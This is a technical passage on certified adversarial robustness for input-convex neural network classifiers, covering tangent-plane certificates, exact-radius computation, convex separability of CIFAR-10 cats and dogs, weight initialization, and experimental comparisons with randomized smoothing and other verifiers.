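In the last row, x² + 1 is positive everywhere, so no input is in class 2. The distance to class 2 is therefore infinite by the usual convention for empty sets, which Kruger, López and Théra (2015) also adopt in *Perturbation of error bounds*. The certificate is still finite because the tangent line at x = 3 crosses zero, even though the score does not. When an operator raises τ and accepts more false alarms, certified radii can therefore increasingly understate the robustness of inputs already in class 1.

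Even a signed distance can lose exactness in this way. For the quadrant in the last example, the signed ℓ2 distance gives an exact certificate of √2 ≈ 1.41 at (1, 1) when τ = 0. Raising τ to 1 shrinks the class 2 region to the inputs with both entries at most −1. The certificate at (1, 1) then rises to 2.41, less than the new exact radius of 2.83. Lowering τ below zero keeps the certificates exact because it expands the region by the same distance in every direction.

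With a nontrivial feature map, the certificate's share of the exact radius can also rise as τ grows. Let φ(x) = (x, |x|) and g(a, b) = a − b. The score is then x − |x|, which is zero for x ≥ 0 and falls at rate 2 as x decreases below zero. At x = 0.1, the exact radius is therefore 0.1 + τ/2, while the certificate with the ℓ∞ norm on the features is τ/2. The certificate is half of the exact radius at τ = 0.2 and 83% of it at τ = 1.

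### Choosing a better tangent plane

The simplest way to improve a certificate is to replace the subgradient that software returns at a kink with a better one. *Dual Certified White-Box Inference for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Liu, Hu and Peng, 2026) gives the example max(x, −2x) at x = 0, where software may return the slope 1. With τ = 1, that slope certifies a radius of 1. But 0 is also a subgradient, and using it proves that the whole line is in class 1.

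Liu and colleagues show that every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 for the ReLU units whose input is zero gives a subgradient of an ICNN, and that every subgradient arises this way. Finding the one with the smallest dual norm is a convex problem, and a linear program for ℓ1 or ℓ∞ distance. The size of this problem depends only on the number of units at zero. They use the shortest subgradient to minimize a network's output, but it also gives the largest certificate available from a tangent plane at x.

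For example, max(x₁, x₂) can be written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1) the ReLU's input is zero, and assigning it slope c there gives the subgradient (c, 1 − c). With c = 0, the certified ℓ2 radius is 1. With c = 0.5, the subgradient has length 0.71 and the certified radius is 1.41, which equals the true distance.

Few inputs lie exactly on a kink, so this method alone helps rarely. But a tangent plane doesn't have to touch the score at x. A plane that touches it at any other point z, with slope s_z, also lies nowhere above it, and gives the radius

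r_z(x) = (m(z) + s_z·(x − z)) / ‖s_z‖\*

whenever the numerator is positive. At (1.01, 1), the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) certifies only 1.01. The plane that touches at z = (1, 1) with slope (0.5, 0.5) certifies 1.42, less than 0.0001 short of the exact radius.

If the margin is negative somewhere, a tangent plane at the nearest boundary point y gives the exact radius. The open ball of radius R(x) around x and the class 2 region are disjoint convex sets, so some plane separates them, and it must pass through y. Its normal vector is a multiple of a subgradient s_y of the score at y. The plane is at distance R(x) from x, so s_y·(x − y) = ‖s_y‖\*R(x), and the formula for r_z(x) with z = y gives R(x).

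For x² − 1 at x = 3, the tangent at z = 2 gives a certified radius of 7/4 = 1.75, and the tangent at the boundary point z = 1 gives 4/2 = 2, which is the true distance. In practice the nearest boundary point y is unknown, but an attack can supply a nearby boundary point to use as z. The certificate is valid even if z is not the nearest one. An attack and one more backward pass may therefore make a loose certificate nearly exact.

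If the margin is never negative, there may be no tangent that gives the exact radius. For example, with τ = 0, the score x² has a single class 2 input, x = 0, where the slope is zero. No tangent to this score gives the exact radius, although tangents at points close to zero give radii arbitrarily close to it.

### Solving for the exact radius

With an identity feature map, one can also compute the exact radius directly by minimizing ‖δ‖ subject to m(x + δ) ≤ 0, which is a convex problem. For an ICNN with ReLU units, it becomes a linear program in ℓ1 or ℓ∞ distance and a quadratic program in ℓ2. The program has a variable z for each unit's output and replaces z = ReLU(a) with the constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a.

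These conditions allow z to be too large, but all later weights on z are nonnegative, so increasing z cannot lower the score. If the score with the inflated values is low enough for class 2, the true score is too. In an ordinary network, a negative weight could turn an inflated value into a falsely low score, so a complete verifier has to account for whether each unit is on or off.

The small network from earlier, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(2x₂ − 1) − 1, shows the difference at (2, 1):

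| Distance | Certified radius | Exact radius | Slope at (1, 0.5) that gives the exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1.5 | (1, 1) |
| ℓ2 | 0.894 | 1.118 | (1, 0.5) |
| ℓ∞ | 0.667 | 1.0 | (1, 0) |

In all three norms, (1, 0.5) is a nearest class 2 input. Lowering x₂ by 0.5 switches off the second unit and reduces the margin by 1. Lowering x₂ further has no effect, so the rest of the reduction must come from x₁. The tangent plane at (2, 1) has slope (1, 2), so it keeps falling as x₂ drops below 0.5, although the margin does not. The point (1, 0.5) lies on a kink, where every slope (1, 2c) with c between 0 and 1 is a subgradient. Each norm requires a different subgradient, shown in the last column.

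Aravkin, Burke and colleagues (2016), in *Level-set methods for convex optimization*, solve problems of this type by exchanging the objective and the constraint. Applied here, their method asks how low the margin can get within a given distance ρ:

v(ρ) = the smallest m(x + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

The function v is convex and never increases, and the exact radius is the smallest ρ at which it reaches zero. Newton's method finds this radius by repeatedly following the tangent to v at the current ρ down to zero. At ρ = 0, v equals m(x) and has slope −‖s‖\*, where s is the subgradient with the smallest dual norm. The first Newton step is therefore m(x)/‖s‖\*, which is the certified radius.

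Later steps approach the exact radius from below, because the tangent to a convex function never lies above it. Every step therefore gives a valid certified radius, and the iteration can stop after any of them. For x² − 1 at x = 3, the first four steps give 1.333, 1.867, 1.992 and 1.99997. For the small network in ℓ1 distance, the first step gives 1 and the second gives the exact radius, 1.5.

The inner minimization need not be exact. Any tangent plane, touching the score at any point z, gives a lower bound on v that is linear in ρ:

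v(ρ) ≥ m(z) + s_z·(x − z) − ρ‖s_z‖\*.

The right-hand side reaches zero at r_z(x), the radius from the tangent plane at z. An unfinished calculation therefore still gives a valid certificate. Aravkin and colleagues also analyse a secant method that uses only upper and lower bounds on v. It converges if the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound always stays below a fixed constant less than 2, and can fail if the ratio is allowed to reach 2.

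These methods require more computation than the original certificate, and the exact radius has to be recomputed for each threshold and norm. A reasonable compromise is to compute the original certificate for every input and do the extra computation only for inputs whose certified radius is smaller than required.

### Upper bounds on the exact radius

The length of any successful attack is an upper bound on the exact radius. If this bound is close to the certified radius, a better certificate would add little. Knowing the slope or curvature of the score can also give an upper bound without searching for an attack.

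The theory of error bounds, which Kruger and colleagues trace back to Hoffman's work on linear inequalities, estimates the distance to a set {m ≤ 0} from the value of m. Suppose every subgradient at a class 1 input has dual norm at least κ > 0. A path that always descends as steeply as possible then lowers the margin by at least κ per unit of distance, so it reaches class 2 within m(x)/κ. Together with the certificate, this gives

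m(x)/‖s‖\* ≤ R(x) ≤ m(x)/κ.

The certified radius is therefore at least κ/‖s‖\* times the exact radius. For |x| − 1, the slope is 1 at every class 1 input, so the lower and upper bounds on the exact radius are equal. For x² − 1, the slope is at least 2 in class 1, and at x = 3 the lower bound is 1.33 and the upper bound is 4. If the slope can get arbitrarily close to zero near the boundary, as for x² with τ = 0, there is no upper bound of this kind.

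A limit on curvature often gives a sharper upper bound. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, so that the dual norm of the gradient changes by at most K per unit of input distance. In the direction of steepest descent, the margin after a distance t is then at most

m(x) − ‖s‖\*t + Kt²/2.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, solve for the distance at which this expression reaches zero:

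t = (‖s‖\* − √(‖s‖\*² − 2Km(x))) / K.

They call this an attack certificate because it proves that an attack of length t exists without running one. The certificate requires 2Km(x) ≤ ‖s‖\*². When this holds, t is at most twice m(x)/‖s‖\*, so for a convex score with an identity map, the original certified radius is at least half the exact radius.

For x² − 1 at x = 3, K = 2 and the formula gives t = 2, which is the exact radius. If the best available estimate were K = 2.2, the formula would give t = 2.32. Above K = 2.25, the condition fails and the formula gives no upper bound.

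Entesari and colleagues also derive a lower bound for networks that need not be convex. This bound must allow for the score curving downwards, so the certified radius in this example is (√(36 + 32) − 6)/2 ≈ 1.12. A convex score cannot curve downwards, so the tangent plane certifies a radius of 1.33 without requiring K.

The curvature formulas don't apply to ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps at kinks. An ICNN can instead use the softplus function log(1 + e^t), which is smooth, convex and increasing. Entesari and colleagues bound the curvature constant K layer by layer. In ℓ2 distance, if an inner map has Lipschitz constant L₁ and curvature constant K₁, and an outer map has L₂ and K₂, the curvature constant of their composition is at most L₂K₁ + K₂L₁². To evaluate a model, they measure the certification gap, which is the share of correctly classified inputs for which neither a certificate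 nor an attack certificate shows whether the prediction can change within a given distance.

### Sharper radii for absolute-value features

With φ(x) = (x, |x|), the score is generally not convex in x, so the convex program can't be used to compute the exact radius. Fixing the sign of every entry of x makes |x| linear and the problem convex again, but d entries have 2^d combinations of signs. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 entries, and so 2^3072 combinations.

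Anderson (2024), in *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation*, rewrites a nonconvex ReLU network as a combination of minima and maxima of linear functions, and proves that the certification problem can then be solved to global optimality through an equivalent convex problem. The rewriting can also cover absolute values, because |t| = max(t, −t). However, verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the rewritten form is likely to be impractically large for some networks.

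A less expensive method keeps the tangent plane in feature space but calculates its lowest value exactly. With u and v again for the parts of the subgradient that belong to x and |x|, the tangent-plane inequality becomes

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) + the sum over i of [uᵢδᵢ + vᵢ(|xᵢ + δᵢ| − |xᵢ|)].

Each term depends on only one entry of δ. Within an ℓ∞ distance ρ, each δᵢ can vary independently between −ρ and ρ, so one can minimize each term separately. Each term has two linear pieces that meet at δᵢ = −xᵢ, so its minimum is at −ρ, ρ, or −xᵢ if that lies between them. The certified radius is the smallest ρ at which the sum of the minima reaches −m(x), and bisection finds it quickly.

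The earlier formula, m(x)/‖ |u| + |v| ‖\*, assumes that every entry lowers the score at its worst possible rate from the start. In fact, the worst rate may apply only after the entry has changed sign. Take the score

2 + x₁ − |x₁| + x₂ − |x₂|

at (0.1, 0.3), with τ = 0. The margin is 2, u = (1, 1) and v = (−1, −1), so the earlier formula gives an ℓ∞ radius of 2/4 = 0.5. But lowering x₁ has no effect for the first 0.1, and lowering x₂ has none for the first 0.3. The margin reaches zero when

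2(ρ − 0.1) + 2(ρ − 0.3) = 2,

which gives ρ = 0.7. This is exact, because the score is linear in the features.

In ℓ1 distance, the attacker has to divide one total amount of change among the entries. If no vᵢ is positive, each further unit of change to an entry has at least as much effect as the last, so the attacker does best by changing only one entry. The ℓ1 radius is then the smallest change required when each entry is changed alone. In the example, this is 1.1 for x₁ and 1.3 for x₂, so the ℓ1 radius is 1.1, compared with 1 from the earlier formula.

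The gain could be large for images. With the features (x − μ, |x − μ|), an entry changes sign only if a pixel value crosses the dataset's average for its colour channel. When the certified radius is small, most pixels are too far from the average to cross it. Their true rates are then |uᵢ + vᵢ| or |uᵢ − vᵢ|, depending on the side of the average, and one of these can be much smaller than |uᵢ| + |vᵢ|. The separate minimization removes the losses from direction and the feature map, leaving only the loss from the curvature of g.

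## Which decisions a convex score can represent

With an identity feature map, a convex score can perfectly separate some pairs of classes but not others, and whether it can may depend on which class is sensitive. Pfrommer and colleagues describe this limit using convex separability. An ordered pair of sets (X₁, X₂) is convexly separable if some nonempty closed convex set contains all of X₂ and no point of X₁. Here X₁ is the set of sensitive inputs and X₂ is the set of harmless ones.

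The earlier example of a ring around a cluster shows why the order matters. The pair is convexly separable if the ring is sensitive, because a disc can cover the cluster and miss the ring, but not if the cluster is sensitive.

If X₁ and X₂ are finite, the pair is convexly separable exactly when no point of X₁ lies in the convex hull of X₂, which is the set of all weighted averages of points in X₂ with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. This is because the hull is closed and every convex set that contains X₂ also contains the hull. For a linear classifier to separate the pair, the hulls of the two sets must be disjoint, which is a stronger condition. For example, with sensitive inputs at −1 and 1 and a single harmless input at 0, the pair is convexly separable, but no single cut-off on the line separates it.

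### Convex regions and convex scores

A convex score can produce a nonempty class 2 region if and only if the region is closed and convex.

The class 2 region is always convex, as the discussion of feature maps showed. It is also closed, because a convex function that is finite everywhere is continuous, so a limit of inputs with m ≤ 0 also has m ≤ 0.

Conversely, for any nonempty closed convex set C, the distance to C is a convex score whose class 2 region at τ = 0 is exactly C. This construction fails for an open disc because the disc's boundary points also have distance zero and would be included in class 2.

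It follows that some convex score classifies every point of X₁ and X₂ correctly exactly when (X₁, X₂) is convexly separable.

### From convex functions to networks

A distance function need not be a neural network, but Pfrommer and colleagues prove that ICNNs with ReLU units can approximate any classifier with a convex score. For any closed and bounded convex set B of inputs and any ε > 0, some such ICNN disagrees with the classifier only on a part of B whose volume is less than ε.

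The proof uses a sequence of networks whose margins approach m from below. They obtain the sequence from an earlier approximation theorem, but tangent planes give a more direct construction. Choose finitely many points in B and let m̂ be the maximum of the tangent planes to m at those points. No tangent plane rises above m, so m̂ doesn't either. Adding points can only raise m̂, and as the points fill B, m̂ converges to m. An ICNN can compute the maximum by adding one plane ℓ at a time to a running maximum a:

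max(a, ℓ) = ℓ + ReLU(a − ℓ).

The running maximum enters with weight 1, which the sign rule allows, and the passthrough connections supply ℓ.

Since m̂ never exceeds m, the network puts every class 2 input in class 2. It errs only where m̂ ≤ 0 < m. Every class 1 input eventually leaves this set, because m̂ rises towards a positive number there. The error sets shrink and no point stays in all of them, so their volume tends to zero.

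For m(x) = x² − 1, the true class 2 region is the interval from −1 to 1. The tangents at −2 and 2 cross zero at −1.25 and 1.25, so their maximum misclassifies a total length of 0.5. Adding the tangents at −1.1 and 1.1 reduces that length to 0.009.

Approximating from below matters because a distance score is exactly zero throughout C, so a network whose output was 0.001 too high everywhere would have no class 2 region. The drawback is that every error is a missed sensitive input close to the boundary. If C has an interior, a designer can instead approximate the signed distance from above, which produces false alarms rather than misses.

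According to *Universal neural network approximation of symmetric polyconvex energies and envelopes* (2026), the simplest convex network that can approximate every convex function is a single layer that takes the maximum of linear functions. The weakness of this network is that it is shallow, and deep ICNNs can be more expressive.

A finite dataset needs no approximation. For each sensitive input xᵢ, let pᵢ be the nearest point, in ℓ2 distance, of the hull of X₂. If the pair is convexly separable, the score

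g(x) = the sum over i of ReLU((xᵢ − pᵢ)·(x − pᵢ))

with τ = 0 classifies every point correctly. The plane through pᵢ perpendicular to xᵢ − pᵢ has the whole hull on one side, since otherwise the hull would contain a point nearer to xᵢ. Every term is therefore zero on X₂, while the term for xᵢ equals ‖xᵢ − pᵢ‖₂² at xᵢ, which is positive. This is an ICNN with one hidden layer, one unit per sensitive input, and output weights of 1.

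### Random points in many dimensions

Pfrommer and colleagues argue that convex separability is common when inputs have many dimensions. Suppose there are M sensitive and N harmless inputs, and all their entries are independent uniform random numbers between −1 and 1. Their theorem gives a probability of separability of at least

1 − (1 − M!N!/(M+N)!)^d,

and of 1 if d ≥ M + N.

The formula comes from considering each entry separately. If an entry is smaller in every sensitive input than in every harmless one, a cut-off on that entry separates the classes. All (M+N)! orderings of an entry's values are equally likely, and M!N! of them put the sensitive inputs first, so each entry has probability M!N!/(M+N)! of separating the classes in this way. Since the entries are independent, the probability that none of the d entries does so is (1 − M!N!/(M+N)!)^d.

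For M = N = 2 and d = 3, a single entry works with probability 4/24 = 1/6, so the bound is 1 − (5/6)³ ≈ 0.42. The true probability is 1, because four random points in three dimensions are the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any two corners from the other two. The bound is low because it counts only planes perpendicular to an axis, and only one order of the classes.

The difference is far greater for images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats and 5,000 of dogs, and each image consists of 3,072 numbers. For these values, the formula gives about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁰⁵. The guarantee for d ≥ M + N does not apply, because d = 3,072 is less than M + N = 10,000.

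A linear classifier is enough for that guarantee too. When d ≥ M + N, the points are linearly independent with probability 1, so some vector a satisfies a·x = 1 for every sensitive input x and a·y = −1 for every harmless input y. The proof of the general bound also uses a hyperplane to separate the classes, so the theorem doesn't show that convex scores have any advantage over linear ones.

For random data, though, the advantage is real, and a different argument proves it. Take a sensitive input x and measure every input along the direction of x. The product x·x is about d/3, while x·y averages zero for an independent harmless input y. If x·y < x·x for every harmless y, some plane has all the harmless inputs on one side and x on the other, so x lies outside their hull. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded numbers strays from its mean, a given y violates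 this condition with probability at most e^(−‖x‖₂²/2). Averaged over x, this is less than 0.856^d. There are MN pairs, so separability fails with probability at most

MN · 0.856^d.

For random data with 5,000 points in each class and 3,072 dimensions, the probability that the classes are not convexly separable is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. The probability that a linear classifier could separate the same points is below 10⁻³⁰⁰, by a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965.

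### Cats and dogs

Photographs are not random noise. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so an image has much less freedom than 3,072 independent numbers, and the random model cannot settle whether real images are separable. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore checked the CIFAR-10 training images directly. For each cat x, they looked for the closest mixture of all 5,000 dogs y₁, …, y₅₀₀₀ by solving

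minimize ‖x − (α₁y₁ + … + α₅₀₀₀y₅₀₀₀)‖₂

over nonnegative weights αⱼ that sum to 1. This is a convex problem, so a solver can find the best mixture. They then did the same for each dog with mixtures of cats.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, every error had an ℓ1 norm of at least 52. For one typical cat, the error was 295 in ℓ1, 6.65 in ℓ2 and 0.38 in ℓ∞. An ℓ1 error of 52 averages 1.7% of the full range per value and implies an ℓ2 error of at least 52/√3072 ≈ 0.94. Rounding error in the solver is far smaller than that, so the training images are convexly separable in both orders.

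An ICNN that classifies all 10,000 training images correctly therefore exists. The one-layer construction above gives such a network with 5,000 hidden units and about 15 million weights. A small variation also gives it large certificates. If the score is the largest of the numbers

(xᵢ − pᵢ)·(x − pᵢ) / ‖xᵢ − pᵢ‖₂

instead of a sum, every slope has length 1, and the certified ℓ2 radius of each training cat equals its distance from the hull of the dogs. This is at least 0.94 for every cat.

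Such a fit may be useless on new images. Pfrommer and colleagues cite two studies that found no CIFAR-10 test image is a mixture of training images. A classifier whose class 2 region is exactly the convex hull of the training dogs therefore labels every training image correctly but labels every test dog a cat.

The networks that Pfrommer and colleagues actually trained were far from a perfect fit. Without a feature map, and without the random crops and flips that usually enlarge the training set, the results were:

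| Sensitive class | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 73.4% | 57.3% |
| Dogs | 77.2% | 63.9% |

The test figures are for the balanced threshold, where guessing gives 50%. Both orders are perfectly separable on the training data, so separability alone doesn't explain why protecting dogs worked better.

The shortfall from 100% may not be a failure of training either, because the theorem guarantees only that some ICNN fits the data, not necessarily one of the size and shape that was trained. The CIFAR-10 network described in the paper has five convolutional layers with 16 channels each. Without the feature map, it has roughly 31,000 weights, about 1/500 as many as the one-layer construction. The paper's usual training also penalizes steep slopes, which enlarges certified radii but somewhat reduces accuracy. Training a larger network without the penalty would show how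 much of the gap is due to the training method.

Pfrommer and colleagues pose the open problem of learning an input-convex classifier with perfect accuracy on these training images. As stated, this problem is easy to solve, because the mixtures from their separability check are the points pᵢ that the one-layer construction requires. The harder question is whether ordinary gradient training can find a perfect fit, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published an example.

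### Why nonnegative weights are hard to train

Standard initialization draws random weights with an average of zero so that positive and negative contributions roughly cancel. The sign rule makes this impossible beyond the first layer of an ICNN. In *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*, Hoedt and Klambauer (2023) suggest that this is why ICNNs often learn slowly.

For example, in a layer with 800 inputs, a common initialization for ReLU networks gives the weights a standard deviation of 0.05. Making them all positive gives an average weight of 0.04, so each unit's sum is about 800 × 0.04 = 32 times the average input. After three such layers, the values are more than 30,000 times larger. The units also become nearly identical, because each adds up the same inputs with positive weights, so the layer carries little more information than a single unit.

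Hoedt and Klambauer calculate starting weights that keep the size of the values and the correlation between units stable from layer to layer. They use negative constants bₖ to cancel the positive average of the sums. They chose a correlation of 1/2 because zero would require weights with zero mean and 1 would make all units equivalent. For a wide layer with N inputs, the weights then have a mean of about 1.85/N and a variance of 1/N. They draw the weights from a log-normal distribution, so most are tiny and a few are much larger.

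They tested this on fully connected networks with five hidden layers and no passthroughs. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ICNNs with the new starting weights reduced the training loss about as well as an ordinary network during the first ten epochs (passes through the data). ICNNs with standard starting weights levelled off at a higher loss, with or without passthroughs. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the new starting weights raised the ICNN's test accuracy almost to that of an ordinary fully connected network.

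The image networks had one convex output per class and chose the largest, so their decision regions need not be convex. Their results therefore do not show that a single convex score can fit the cat and dog images. A test on predicting chemical toxicity is closer to the problem here, since each of its twelve yes-or-no questions had its own convex score. In that test, the new starting weights raised the average area under the ROC curve from 78.3% to 80.6%, close to the result for ordinary networks.

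Good starting weights for convolutional ICNNs are harder to find. Hoedt and Klambauer analysed convolutional layers but report that strong experimental results are still missing, possibly because the correlations are more complicated. As a rule of thumb, Pfrommer and colleagues drew the starting weights of their convolutional networks uniformly between 0 and 0.005, and they called for a more principled method. Later papers that use Hoedt and Klambauer's initialization method for other kinds of ICNN include *Regional Frequency-Constrained Planning for the Optimal Sizing of Power Systems* (2025) and *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026).

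The weights also have to stay nonnegative during training. The simplest way is clipping, which sets negative weights to zero after every step. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) warns that this can slow training by undoing part of each update, and suggests a moderately higher learning rate, which helps on some problems. Another way is to write each weight as log(1 + e^u) and train the unrestricted number u. The gradient for u then includes the factor 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which is only 0.0067 at u = −5, so a weight close to zero barely changes. In the tests in *Learning Physics-Consistent Material Behavior from Dynamic Displacements* (2024), clipping worked better than this substitution.

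Siahkoohi (2026), in *A lift for input-convex neural net training*, tries to free such stuck weights. During training, a second network takes each batch of data as input and adds a varying amount to u, which lets weights near zero move more. The method helped most where many weights had got stuck. On an image reconstruction task, it reached its best result about three times sooner than the plain substitution. With Hoedt and Klambauer's starting weights, the plain substitution did not learn that task within the allotted time, while clipping did in every run. Starting weights that work with one way of enforcing the sign rule may therefore fail with another.

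On CIFAR-10 with all ten classes, the benefit was smaller. Siahkoohi's method had the highest median test accuracy of the four he compared, but its learning curves overlapped with those of clipping and the plain substitution. He ended each run when accuracy on held-out images stopped improving, so the experiment does not show whether any of the methods could reach a perfect fit.

A closer fit might not improve accuracy on new images, because the cat and dog networks were already 13 to 16 percentage points less accurate on test images than on training images. Sivaprasad and colleagues reported that convex networks overfit less than ordinary ones, but Hoedt and Klambauer did not see this benefit.

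## What the experiments found

Pfrommer and colleagues compared the certificates of feature-convex networks with those of seven other methods on four tasks. Each task had two classes, pixel values between 0 and 1, and up to 1,000 test inputs. Every method used a balanced threshold.

### The tasks and the networks

The networks had to distinguish 3s from 8s on MNIST, shirts from T-shirts on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and cats from dogs on CIFAR-10. Pfrommer and colleagues chose these pairs because they are among the hardest to tell apart.

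The fourth experiment used Malimg, which stores each malware file as an image with one pixel per byte. The task was to separate Allaple.A, the largest family with 2,949 files, from an equally large random sample of the other 24 families. The mixed sample was the sensitive class, and Allaple.A stood in for harmless programs.

| Task | Numbers per input | Convex network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 3 or 8 | 784 | Two hidden layers, with 200 and 50 units |
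| Malimg | 262,144 | Two hidden layers, with 200 and 50 units |
| Fashion-MNIST shirts | 784 | Three convolutional layers with 4 channels |
| CIFAR-10 cats or dogs | 3,072 | Five convolutional layers with 16 channels |

Only the CIFAR-10 network needed the absolute-value features. The two fully connected networks reached high accuracy on the raw input, and a feature map made little difference on Fashion-MNIST.

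The training loss was the usual cross-entropy plus λ times a penalty on the ℓ2 length of the gradient, with λ between 0.0075 and 0.075 depending on the task. Cross-entropy rewards large margins on the correct side of the threshold and the penalty encourages small gradients, both of which enlarge the certified radii. The penalty targets the ℓ2 radius directly, but it also tends to enlarge the ℓ1 radius because it favours many small slopes over a few large ones.

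### The competing methods

Three competitors used randomized smoothing with Gaussian, Laplacian or uniform noise. Each took a vote over 10,000 noisy copies of the input, using a much larger image network than the convex one. Pfrommer and colleagues tried four noise levels on every dataset and extrapolated the radii to what 100,000 copies would give if the votes split in the same proportions. A fourth competitor, splitting noise, is a deterministic relative of smoothing. It certifies ℓ1 changes, but only between a fixed set of pixel levels.

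Two competing methods were networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. One used Cayley layers, which multiply their input by an orthogonal matrix and so preserve its ℓ2 length. The other was an ℓ∞-distance net, in which each unit outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a stored vector, so the output changes by no more than the input does in the ℓ∞ norm.

The last competitor was α,β-CROWN, which won the international neural network verification competitions in 2021 and 2022. It bounds the network's output with linear functions and, where the bounds are too loose, analyzes the on and off states of individual ReLU units separately. It reports only whether it can prove an input safe at a radius chosen in advance and does not return a radius itself.

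Most of these methods are built for one norm, so Pfrommer and colleagues converted the methods' radii to the other norms, a step the feature-convex certificate doesn't need. An ℓ2 radius is also valid in ℓ1, but converting an ℓ1 radius to ℓ2 divides it by √d.

### Results in the three norms

In ℓ1 distance, the certified radii of the feature-convex classifiers were similar to or larger than those of every competing method on all four tasks, and only α,β-CROWN had comparable radii. On Malimg, they were about a hundred times larger than those from smoothing. Each byte can change by at most 1 on the pixel scale, so a radius of r guarantees that changing fewer than r bytes will not change the prediction, but reordering instructions can alter more bytes than that.

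Part of this gap arises because smoothing limits the radius it can certify. Even if all n noisy copies get the same answer, sampling proves only that the true share of votes for that answer is at least 0.001^(1/n), at the failure probability of 0.001 used here. For n = 100,000, that limits the Gaussian radius to 3.81 times the standard deviation of the noise. The Malimg noise had a standard deviation of 14, so no file's radius could exceed 53.

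In ℓ2 distance, the feature-convex radii were generally slightly smaller than those from Gaussian smoothing.

The ℓ∞-distance nets had by far the largest certified ℓ∞ radii on MNIST. They also had the largest on Fashion-MNIST, though with slightly lower accuracy. They never did better than guessing at telling cats from dogs, so Pfrommer and colleagues left them out of that comparison. They could learn to tell planes from cars, where large areas of blue sky identify the planes. The feature-convex classifiers' ℓ∞ radii were comparable to those from smoothing and α,β-CROWN on all four tasks.

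### Why the advantage is in ℓ1

The denominator of the ℓ1 radius is the ℓ∞ norm of the gradient, which is its largest absolute entry. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that this entry shrinks as the number of pixels grows, because the classifier depends less on any single pixel. The denominator of the ℓ∞ radius is the sum of all the absolute entries, which does not shrink for this reason.

The comparison with smoothing depends on image size. If each pixel is copied into a block of four and the classifier first averages each block, its margins stay the same, but a slope of w on an old pixel becomes a slope of w/4 on each of the four new ones. The largest slope falls to a quarter of its old value, the ℓ2 length of the gradient falls to half, and the sum of the slopes does not change.

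Averaging four pixels also halves independent noise, so smoothing can use noise twice as strong and get the same votes, which doubles its certified ℓ2 radius. The ℓ1 radius also only doubles, because Gaussian smoothing certifies the same radius in both norms.

| Method | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex | 4 times larger | 2 times larger | unchanged |
| Gaussian smoothing | 2 times larger | 2 times larger | unchanged |

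Multiplying the number of pixels by k therefore improves the feature-convex ℓ1 radius by a factor of √k relative to smoothing and does not change the comparison in the other norms. A Malimg image has 334 times as many pixels as an MNIST image, so the improvement would be a factor of about 18. This calculation fits the pattern of the results, although real images are not enlarged copies of smaller ones.

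### Computing time

Pfrommer and colleagues measured the average time per input on a single graphics card, in seconds:

| Method | MNIST | Malimg | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex | 0.0016 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 2.16 | 111.9 | 2.41 | 5.78 |
| Splitting noise | 0.60 | 994.5 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| α,β-CROWN, one radius | 6.09 | 6.14 | 6.43 | 9.13 |
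| Cayley layers | 0.0005 | not run | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| ℓ∞-distance net | 0.138 | not run | 0.115 | not run |

Smoothing with Laplacian or uniform noise took about as long as smoothing with Gaussian noise. On Malimg, the feature-convex certificate was about 38,000 times faster than Gaussian smoothing.

Some of this speed comes from the size of the networks. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, a feature-convex certificate takes the equivalent of three forward passes and smoothing takes 10,000, a ratio of about 3,300. The rest of the difference on Malimg is probably because smoothing had to run a deep convolutional network on every noisy copy.

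Cayley layers were three times faster than the convex network on MNIST, where both methods used fully connected networks with 200 and 50 hidden units. A Lipschitz certificate needs no backward pass. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the Cayley networks were about 25 times slower, but they were deeper networks of a standard type, while the convex networks were very small.

Smoothing is randomized, so an attacker who repeatedly submits the same altered input will eventually get a wrong answer, even within the certified radius. A feature-convex classifier always gives the same answer to the same input.

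### What the penalty and the features contribute

Pfrommer and colleagues repeated the cat and dog experiment with several values of λ, including zero. A stronger penalty on the gradient gave larger radii and lower accuracy, and beyond a certain strength it brought little further benefit.

They also trained the same network without the absolute-value features. Accuracy fell, but the certified radii were generally larger. They attribute the difference in radii to the feature map's Lipschitz constant, which appears in the denominator of the certified radius. In ℓ1 distance that constant is 2, so the features have to double the ratio of margin to slope to give the same radius. Some of this loss can be avoided by using the formula derived earlier, which adds the slopes for x and |x| entry by entry and gives radii at least as large from the same trained network.

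The features also made the results similar whether cats or dogs were the sensitive class. Without them, the network was about 7 percentage points more accurate when dogs were the sensitive class.

*Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2023) applies the combinations of minima and maxima that Anderson used for exact certification to the one-sided setting, to get around the limits of a convex score. The score is the smallest of several convex functions, so the class 2 region is a union of convex regions, which can surround a sensitive cluster without a feature map. This score also has a fast certificate. An input leaves class 1 only if at least one of the functions falls to zero, so the smallest of their tangent-plane radii is a valid radius for the whole classifier.

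### Other digits and other malware

To see whether 3 and 8 were typical, Pfrommer and colleagues trained a network for each of the 90 ordered pairs of MNIST digits, with 10 passes through the data instead of 60. The pairs with the smallest radii included 3 and 8, 2 and 8, 5 and 8, 4 and 9, and 7 and 9. Pairs with a 0 or a 1 were usually easy.

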